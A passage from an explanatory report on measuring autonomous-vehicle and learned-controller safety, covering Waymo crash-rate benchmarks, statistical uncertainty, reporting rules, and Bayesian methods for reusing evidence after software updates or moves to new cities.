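The corrected benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as the IIHS one. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. If Waymo had used the corrected regional rates in all four cities, its advantage there would have been about 68%.

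Waymo's weighting is the better match because a human driver on the same streets would meet the same traffic. But the weighting makes the result depend on a model of how crash risk varies within a city. That model uses yearly average traffic, so it cannot adjust for the time of day.

A smaller mismatch affects the IIHS total. Its human rate of 4.06 weights each city by how far people drive there, but Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix and only a tenth in Los Angeles. Weighting the cities by Waymo's driving instead gives a human rate of 3.84 and a reduction of 67%, so the choice of weights hardly matters.

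Neither study can adjust for speed limits. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo may drive mostly on slow roads, or it may avoid more crashes on fast ones, but nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to tell which.

Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but this seems to explain little of the difference in insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers in general and 86% lower than for drivers of recent models. Injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively.

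Averages for human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, but no reliable figures exist for how many miles such people drive.

### Empty cars and remote staff

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had passengers.

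Jang estimated this effect across all driverless operators. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo's advantage also reflects having fewer crashes, so the 42% does not apply to that advantage as a whole.

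Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Per million miles, its cars had 0.29 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, against a human benchmark of 1.61. That is also an 82% reduction, and this benchmark includes no correction for unreported crashes. The airbag result is good evidence that neither empty cars nor the correction produced most of the difference.

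Empty trips also matter because they add mileage without taking anyone anywhere. If 40% of a taxi's miles are empty, carrying a passenger one mile takes 1.67 miles of driving. An 82% reduction per vehicle mile then becomes a 70% reduction per passenger mile, compared with someone driving their own car. Waymo does not publish its mileage with and without passengers, so the real figure is unknown.

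The crash rates also reflect the work of Waymo's remote staff. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

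Both the software and the worker failed to recognise the signals. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Neither safety study would count the event because there was no crash. Waymo's safety page gives crashes and miles but not the number of requests for help, so analysts cannot estimate how the software would perform without its staff.

### How much could be luck

The human records contain hundreds of thousands of crashes, so nearly all the random uncertainty comes from Waymo's much smaller count. If Waymo had k crashes, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to the human rate is

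observed ratio × e^(±1.96/√k)

For the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the ratio is 0.32 and the formula gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, matching the published one. Waymo's 82% reduction, based on 183 injury crashes, has an interval of about 79% to 85%. This is narrower than the gap between the two San Francisco benchmarks would suggest, because the formula accounts only for chance, not for an unsuitable benchmark or a wrong correction for unreported crashes. In a record this large, those errors are bigger concerns than chance.

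When there are only a few crashes, chance largely determines the observed rate, and the analyst needs to calculate an exact confidence interval from the Poisson distribution. In Austin, Waymo had two police-reportable crashes in 555,000 miles, or 3.60 per million, slightly above the human rate of 3.48. The exact interval runs from about one-eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate, so the result was not good evidence of a problem and could not rule one out. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury-crash rate 84% below its benchmark.

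Early estimates for the whole fleet were similarly rough. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles. That rate is based on about three crashes, so its interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. The current rate of 0.67 is well within that interval, so the rise from 0.41 is not evidence that the cars have become less safe.

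Waymo's most impressive figure is a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, based on about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The exact confidence interval is roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and leaves a case out of the count as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

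### Why deaths take so many more miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive for their safety to be measured. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles.

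Waymo has now driven almost that far, but at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark includes drivers in the same position, so a fair count has to include this crash.

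Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. To estimate a rate to within 20%, an analyst needs about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this takes 8.8 billion miles at the national death rate. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need 44 years to drive 8.8 billion. If its cars' death rate were 80% below the national rate, the estimate would take five times as many miles. Measuring the injury-crash rate to the same precision takes far fewer, because Waymo's cars are in 96 injury crashes in about 142 million miles.

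A less demanding goal is to show only that the fatal-crash rate is below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Waymo does not report deaths separately, but its count of about three serious crashes includes any fatal ones for which it has the police report. If one of the three was fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 1.7% chance of having at most one fatal crash. If all three were fatal, the chance of having at most three would be 15%.

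Waymo considers its mileage too low to draw a conclusion about deaths. By 500 million miles, the same human benchmark would predict 11 fatal crashes, and three or fewer involving Waymo vehicles would be strong evidence that its rate is lower. The benchmark may be biased in Waymo's favor because it includes city roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where none of the Waymo crashes in the study occurred.

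Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that companies could not demonstrate safety in this way before carrying the public. Waymo's record does not contradict this, because the company accumulated nearly all of its driverless miles after it began carrying the public.

### Crashes are not controller failures

A crash rate includes crashes caused by other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an inflated airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving one. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in four, and in the other two nothing touched the Waymo.

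One of those two began with a clear failure of the automated system. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but after more than two minutes, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two people in it complained of back pain.

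Waymo's counting rules exclude this incident from its crash rate because nothing hit its car. The rule is reasonable for a comparison with police records, which leave out human drivers who cause a crash without touching anyone. An analyst measuring the controller's reliability would count at least one failure. It began when the car took the wrong road, and it would have been a failure even if every other driver had got past safely.

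The reviewers found that nearly all of Waymo's possible mistakes involved too much caution. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Two other Waymos may have braked unnecessarily before they were rear-ended. The automated system may have contributed to perhaps eight crashes, counting these, a few similar cases and the freeway stop. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period, so the rate would be below 0.1 per million miles, about a tenth of the rate for all 78 crashes.

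That estimate relies on Waymo's own descriptions. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. When a language model was used to classify these crashes from the companies' descriptions, its results matched the contact data in only seven. The wording apparently made the automated vehicle's role look more passive than the contact data did, and it could also mislead a human reader.

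Crashes in which a Waymo is hit from behind make up a large part of the company's crash record, mainly because other crashes have become so rare. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by its benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often per mile than they did with human-driven cars, although the interval just includes no difference. Needless braking by Waymos may still cause some rear-end crashes, but the rates give no sign that it outweighs the cars' advantages.

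Most controller failures cause no crash. NHTSA's investigation of Waymos that hit gates, chains and similar barriers, or broke traffic laws, gathered 367 reports, of which 109 involved a crash and one involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. An injury-crash rate would have counted only one of the 367 reported events.

Regulators sometimes act on failures that crash rates don't capture. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, which the state called an "imminent hazard to public safety". Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving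 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Cars with a low crash rate on city streets can still have a serious defect on freeways, and Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets.

### When a human driver supervises

Tesla sells a system that steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads, but the driver has to watch and take over when necessary. If the driver prevents a dangerous mistake by the software, it doesn't appear in the crash record. Suppose the software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and drivers catch 99% of them, leaving one crash. A new version makes only 20, but drivers come to trust it and catch 95%, which also leaves one crash. The software makes 80% fewer dangerous errors, but the crash rate is the same. Without a driver, the first version would have had up to 100 crashes per million miles and the second up to 20.

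This loss of attention is a known risk. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much. Tesla's published crash rates for supervised driving measure the software and driver together, so they cannot show how the software would perform alone. Tesla counts a crash if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore not count a crash in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact.

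Counting the occasions when drivers take over is an unreliable way to recover the missing failures. California has required companies testing automated cars to report these "disengagements" every year, along with their test mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why the counts are a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over when the software would have coped, and a distracted one may miss a dangerous situation that happens to end well. The count also depends on how well the software detects its own problems, since some disengagements begin with a warning from the car.

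A company can improve its disengagement figures by telling test drivers to intervene less, which makes testing more dangerous. Even a real fall in disengagements does not prove that the latest version is safe. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found them useful for planning tests. They advise against using the models' forecasts for safety decisions, because any update can introduce new faults.

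Replaying each takeover in a simulator is more informative. Engineers remove the driver's action and estimate whether the car would have crashed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applies this method to 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators and reports the simulated collisions alongside the real ones. Only one simulated collision involved a Waymo rear-ending another vehicle, which had cut in and immediately braked. Engineers have to assume how other road users would have reacted, which weakens the method, and it cannot account for dangerous moments that nobody recorded.

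### What operators have to report

The US order covers both driverless cars and supervised systems such as Tesla's. Since the order changed in June 2025, companies with driverless cars must promptly report any crash that involves a death, hospital treatment, an inflated airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report lesser crashes monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000. For supervised systems, companies must report only the more serious crashes. Analysts comparing federal crash reports over time have to allow for this change, because excluding minor contacts would reduce the number of reports even if driving stayed the same.

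The order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other US operators publish few or none, so the IIHS study has a crash rate only for Waymo. The study found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in 2023, and 64 involving Waymo's. Those totals don't show which company's cars were safer because they don't account for miles driven. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined crash reports with mileage that both companies had given a California regulator. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed considerably more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers did, and Waymo's crashed less often.

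Understanding AI notes that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had two injury crashes in July 2025, with none in the reports that followed. Tesla redacts almost everything else in its crash reports, including most of the descriptions. Without mileage figures, we can't tell whether two injury crashes are a good record or a very bad one.

Jang compared the mix of crash types in the federal file with the mix among human drivers' crashes, a comparison that does not require mileage data. The share of single-vehicle crashes in the file was between a fifth and just over half of the share among human drivers' crashes, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share. This method includes every operator, but it cannot detect a company whose cars have ten times as many crashes of every type, because the mix would be the same.

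The file's categories can also mislead. Filtering for crashes with no driver or operator yields 456 from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them involving Waymo. Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator, so an analyst using this obvious filter would exclude Cruise without noticing.

European rules put more of the duty on manufacturers and produce less public data. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of serious safety events and to report regularly on performance in service. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. It also requires a recorder that logs when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft global regulation with wider duties to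 monitor vehicles in service, and scheduled it for a final vote in June. None of these rules creates a public file of individual crashes like the American one.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised driving reported separately. They also want one record per crash, standard injury categories and a field showing who or what was in control just before impact.

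### Learned control in plants and buildings

Industrial companies have used learned controllers for several years, but they usually announce the savings and keep the fault logs private. One of the better-known cases is a chemical plant in Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials, where a controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error towards a goal that engineers set. Workers had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automation could not cope with the column's changing heat supply.

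The companies reported stable operation and products that met their specifications, and the plant adopted the controller permanently in 2023 after about a year of use. If nothing failed in the 35 days, those 840 hours give a 95% upper bound of about 3,600 failures per million hours. A full year without failures would lower the bound to about 340, still 34 times the FAA's limit for turbine engines. The announcements omitted the number of alarms and how often workers took back control, so even these bounds depend on the assumption that nothing failed.

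Google has let a learned system set the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes, the system chooses new settings from thousands of sensor readings, and the ordinary control system checks them against fixed limits. Operators can switch back to rule-based control at any time. The company reported energy savings of about 30%, but not the hours under learned control, how many settings the checks rejected, or how often operators switched back. With those three figures, an outsider could estimate how often the learned system makes errors and how often the safeguards catch them.

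Loon, Alphabet's former internet-balloon company, came closer to a fair comparison. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, its engineers compared a learned navigation controller with their conventional one on similar balloons. The learned controller kept its balloons within range of a target for longer. The experiment measured performance rather than reliability, and 39 days is too short to reveal rare failures. The Japanese plant has records of the same column under manual and learned control, and could publish a more useful comparison by releasing the hours and faults for both.

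## Keeping the evidence valid after an update or a move to a new place

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles were driven by more than one version of its software. A company that retrains its model, or uses the same model in another city, has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

### Three ways to treat an old record

One policy is to start collecting evidence again from zero after every change. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for autonomous cars, treats crash statistics as invalid once anyone changes the code. This policy is simple, and a company cannot avoid it by exaggerating how similar two versions are. But a fleet that had just completed 300,000 failure-free hours would have to repeat them after a one-line correction. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*,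 suggest that the similar rule in IEC 61508 is too strict. Small changes can badly damage reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so than before.

The opposite policy is to pool all the data from before and after the change. This makes the most of scarce data, and it is correct when the change cannot affect the failure rate. Otherwise, a bad new version can go unnoticed because the old version's long record dominates the pooled rate. If the old version ran for ten million hours without failing and the new one fails once in its first 10,000 hours, the pooled rate is 0.1 failures per million hours, while the new version's own rate is 100 per million.

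A middle option is to give the old record partial credit, counting it as evidence about the new version only as far as there is reason to believe that the change did no harm. Regulators already accept arguments of this kind. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) report in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that US rules allow simplified approval of a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and that French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before. Such rules do not specify how much confidence an assessor may take from the older system.

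### An example with two possible failure rates

Bayesian inference can put a number on partial credit. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a new version fails once per million hours, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails ten times as often. After T million hours without a failure, the probability that they have the worse version is

0.1e^(−10T) / [0.1e^(−10T) + 0.9e^(−T)]

The table gives this remaining doubt for three different starting beliefs.

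| Initial belief in the better rate | Doubt after 30,000 hours | Doubt after 300,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 0.07% |

The first 30,000 hours without a failure barely change engineers' confidence in a release, because even the worse version has a 74% chance of getting through them. For the first few weeks, nearly all of that confidence comes from what they believed beforehand. Engineers who start at 50% confidence need about 244,000 failure-free hours to reach 90%.

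A failure has a much larger effect because it multiplies the odds of the worse version by ten. For the engineers who started with 90% confidence, doubt is 7% after one failure in 300,000 hours and 46% after one failure in 30,000 hours.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In practice, engineers cannot assume that a new version has one of only two possible failure rates. They usually spread their initial belief over all rates with a mathematically convenient curve, but when failures are few, the result depends heavily on which curve they choose. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, does not require them to choose one.

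The assessor begins by stating only the beliefs that the evidence can support. In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident that a type of autonomous car meets its engineering goal, a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of US drivers. The assessor does not specify how the 90% is distributed among rates that meet the goal, or the 10% among rates that miss it.

Infinitely many distributions fit those beliefs, so the next step is to find the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the data come in. If the claim is that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and nobody has died, that distribution puts all of the 90% exactly at the goal and all of the 10% just above the human rate. Putting the 10% at a much higher rate would reduce confidence less, because a rate that high would probably have caused a death already.

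The last step is to update that distribution on the miles driven. With an initial confidence θ in the goal ε, a claimed limit p and n miles without a death,

confidence in the claim = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

If θ is 90%, 69 million miles are enough for 95% confidence, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without any initial belief. If θ is 10%, it takes 476 million. No number of miles can support a limit stricter than the goal, because the assessor stated no initial belief about lower rates.

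The method requires many more miles once someone dies. To support a limit of 4.1 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor who started with 90% confidence in the goal needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for one who started by treating every rate as equally likely. The 90% confidence might rest entirely on rates so low that a death would be almost impossible, so a single death counts heavily against it.

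The least favourable distribution also depends on the claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive it for the chance that software will handle a given number of future uses without failing, and get a different distribution from the one above. An assessor who reuses a distribution that was cautious for another claim will get an answer that is too optimistic. The method also assumes that failures are independent, and even small departures from independence can change the result considerably.

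### From one version to the next

To cover an update, Zhao and colleagues add a belief φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven a miles and the new one b miles, all without a death. The lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs is very nearly

G / (G + H + D)

where

- G = (φ + θ − 1)e^(−ε(a + b)), for the case where both versions meet the goal
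- H = (1 − θ)e^(−p(a + b)), for the case where both are just worse than the limit
- D = (1 − φ)e^(−pb), for the case where the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just worse than the limit.

Miles on the old version reduce H but not D. Only miles on the new version can remove the suspicion that the update made a good system worse.

After 69 million miles on the old version, an assessor who is certain that the update did no harm (φ = 100%) needs no new miles to keep 95% confidence. If φ is 99%, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million. A fresh assessment of the new version, starting from 90% confidence that it meets the goal, would take only 69 million miles. By this formula, the old record therefore saves driving only if φ is above about 95%. However, a fresh assessment may not be possible, because the assessor may be able to justify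 the 90% starting confidence for the old version but not for the retrained one.

With φ at 99%, the formula requires no new miles if the old version has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles. Above 14 billion, the requirement returns and grows, because an extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and the stated beliefs allow the new one to be worse in exactly that case.

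Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect by assuming a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. Under this belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse does not depend on the old version's true failure rate. The belief is reasonable if engineers add an independent safety monitor, since the new system should fail only where the old one also failed. It is much harder to justify after retraining, because new weights can fail in situations that the old ones handled.

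An assessor who is certain that an update improved the system still cannot simply reuse the old version's range of likely failure rates for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this gives an optimistic result once the new version has run for a while without failing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old version failed 1,000 times per million hours and a 90% chance that it failed only once. If the same rates applied to the new version, a trial of 30,000 hours without failure would practically rule out the rate of 1,000. But the update might have reduced a rate of 1,000 to 20, and the trial is weaker evidence against that rate because a version that fails 20 times per million hours has a 55% chance of passing.

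### Where the 90% comes from

The weak point of all these calculations is the initial belief that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this belief, although engineers often rely on it informally.

A company's own release history is the most obvious source for an initial belief that an update is harmless. If 29 updates in a row did no harm, and the next one is similar, the company can be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 10%. But it takes hundreds of thousands of hours of operation to establish that even one update did no harm. An update can also be harmless in most respects and dangerous in one, like the Waymo release that mishandled stopped school buses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reliability-growth model could supply the initial belief, provided that its past predictions at 99% confidence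 were nearly always correct. Few people have checked such models at that confidence level.

Regression tests rerun situations that earlier versions faced to check whether the new version still handles them. They are good at catching old faults that return. If developers also trained the model on those situations, a pass mostly shows that it has learned those specific cases, so developers should keep some out of training.

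Simulation can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, and running the old and new versions through the same scenarios cancels some of the simulator's errors. But simulation cannot reveal a fault whose trigger is missing from the simulator.

Replay uses real recorded inputs, but they stop being valid once the new version acts differently from the recorded one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this problem for a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, later recordings can show whether that was right. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, with the same uncertainty about other drivers' reactions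 as in Waymo's simulated takeovers.

They also show that a log needs to record the type of each failure. Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions by one software version in one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A new version with no needless interventions and four missed hazards would have the same total number of failures but twice as many dangerous ones. An assessor who sees only totals can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious.

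No formula converts a pass in these tests into 90% belief. A company could get closer by checking how many earlier releases passed the same tests and then proved worse in service.

### Taking the same model to a new place

When only the place changes, the analyst can look for reasons to believe that the new conditions are no harder. Difficult situations must be no more common there, and the controller must handle each kind of situation as well as before. Traffic counts and weather records can help show whether difficult situations are more common. Even a small difference, such as an unfamiliar design of traffic signal, can make the controller handle a situation worse.

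*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace only about 120 in summer. If the car already has 200 failure-free summer situations, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the target from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

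The ratio of 1,000 to 120 applies only to the beliefs in that example. Inferring a 90% belief from 14% and 9% also takes judgement, since fewer adverse situations would not help if summer brought a kind that the car handles badly. Local driving is still necessary, and Waymo's first 555,000 miles in Austin showed that it takes time to become informative.

### Releasing a new version

A release procedure can begin by classifying the change, because that determines how much of the old evidence still applies.

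| Change | Old evidence that still applies | Main check before wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor added | Nearly all, if the monitor cannot cause new failures | False alarms and side effects |
| Hand-written code corrected | The record of functions that the change cannot affect | Regression tests and a short trial |
| Model retrained, with the same sensors and limits | The hardware record, with partial credit for the model | Regression tests, simulation, replay and a staged trial |
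| New sensors or a new type of model | The record of retained hardware | A full assessment of the decision function |
| Same model in a new city | The record of situations common to both places | Local situations and a staged trial |

The company then installs the new version in a small part of the fleet. If 100 cars each run ten hours a day, it collects 1,000 hours a day. The table shows the chance that a trial will stop if the rule is to stop at the first failure.

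| True failures per million hours | Trial of 30,000 hours | Trial of 300,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 26% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A month-long trial will therefore probably catch a disastrous update but miss one that is ten times worse than intended. The longer trial catches both, but it also rejects a good version about a quarter of the time and would take the 100 cars 300 days. A company that updates its model every month will replace each version before that trial ends, so its confidence in each version still depends mostly on what it believed before release.

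A version fails at the same rate per hour of driving however many cars use it. If it fails ten times per million hours, it will average three failures in 300,000 hours whether 100 cars or 4,000 drive them. A small fleet takes longer to drive those hours, which gives staff time to notice the first failure before the others happen.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how fast a fleet can grow. It calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed level. In the two-rate example, if the company accepts a 5% risk of a failure, the horizon is about 28,000 hours at the start and 49,000 after 300,000 failure-free hours. For 100 cars, that is an increase from four weeks to seven. But a fleet can easily grow faster than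 the evidence for it, since 4,000 cars would use up even the longer horizon in 29 hours.

The company needs to set its stopping rules before the trial, including which events count, how many it will tolerate and after how many hours it will decide. Otherwise staff can find a reason to excuse each new failure. Checking the results repeatedly also leads to stopping trials unnecessarily. If a team checks the data five times and stops at any result that had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, it will stop about 14% of trials in which nothing is wrong.

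Running the old and new versions at the same time, on randomly assigned cars in the same area, removes differences in weather, season and traffic. Failures are usually too rare for this comparison, but near misses may be common enough. If both groups drive the same number of hours and the new version has 35 of the 55 near misses, a split at least that bad for the new version would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the groups share remote staff, a new version that requests help too often will also delay replies to the old version's cars, which makes the difference between the versions look smaller than it is.

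Withdrawing an update is only useful if the old version still works with the current maps, sensors and other software, so engineers should test switching back before they release the update. If the update corrected a dangerous fault, withdrawing it restores that fault, and it may be safer to restrict where the cars drive until another correction is ready.

Some developers will have to release a system before they can be confident in it. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that this can be tolerable if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from the field quickly reduces the uncertainty. The condition about expected safety is essential because pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk, and a company cannot justify exposing them to it with evidence that it will only have later.

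### Updates in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recalls show how an operator and its regulators have handled updates. In the school-bus case, the company found the first known event through its own monitoring, about a week after the faulty release had reached most of the fleet. The federal investigation and the recall came later, so regulators responded to a defect already in service rather than assessing the update before its release.

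After the construction-zone failures, Waymo used a procedure similar to the one above. It imposed a restriction, corrected the software and returned to freeways gradually, with cars going back about a month before passengers. But in November 2026, more than three months after passengers returned, California barred the company from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Months of freeway driving are weak evidence of whether a correction works if few of the cars encounter a closed lane.

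European aviation guidance requires applicants to plan their data collection before approval. This makes a bad update easier to detect, but the regulator still has to decide how much of the old record counts as evidence.

### Field data in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence consists of facts people can check, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Operating data are one kind of evidence, alongside test results, formal proofs and expert judgement.

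Suppose a company claims that version 3.2 of its controller fails no more than ten times per million hours in a certain city. Its evidence might include 300,000 failure-free hours on version 3.1, tests that compare the two versions, and 30,000 hours on version 3.2. The company has to state how strongly it believes that version 3.2 is no worse than version 3.1, and why. If it says 90%, a reviewer who finds that too generous can substitute 50% and check whether the claim still holds. The reviewer cannot do this if the company reports only a combined total of 330,000 hours.

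Field data can also show that a safety case no longer holds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends an argument that covers future releases as well as the current one, and mentions safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim is still valid. In the earlier example, the controller fails mainly in rare situations, so its failure rate depends on how common those situations are. If the safety case assumes that they make up 0.1% of operation, the company can monitor that share. It would expect about ten hours of rare situations in 10,000 hours of operation. If it logged 100, the company would know that the assumption was wrong, probably before any failure. This works only for situations that the software or the staff can recognise.

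An operator may not know that it needs to revise its safety case. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications use models maintained by another company, which may change them without notice. If the supplier of a controller's perception model does this, the operator's failure counts will mix two systems under one version number. The operator therefore needs a contract that prohibits unannounced changes, or a technical check that detects them, before using its service record in a safety case.
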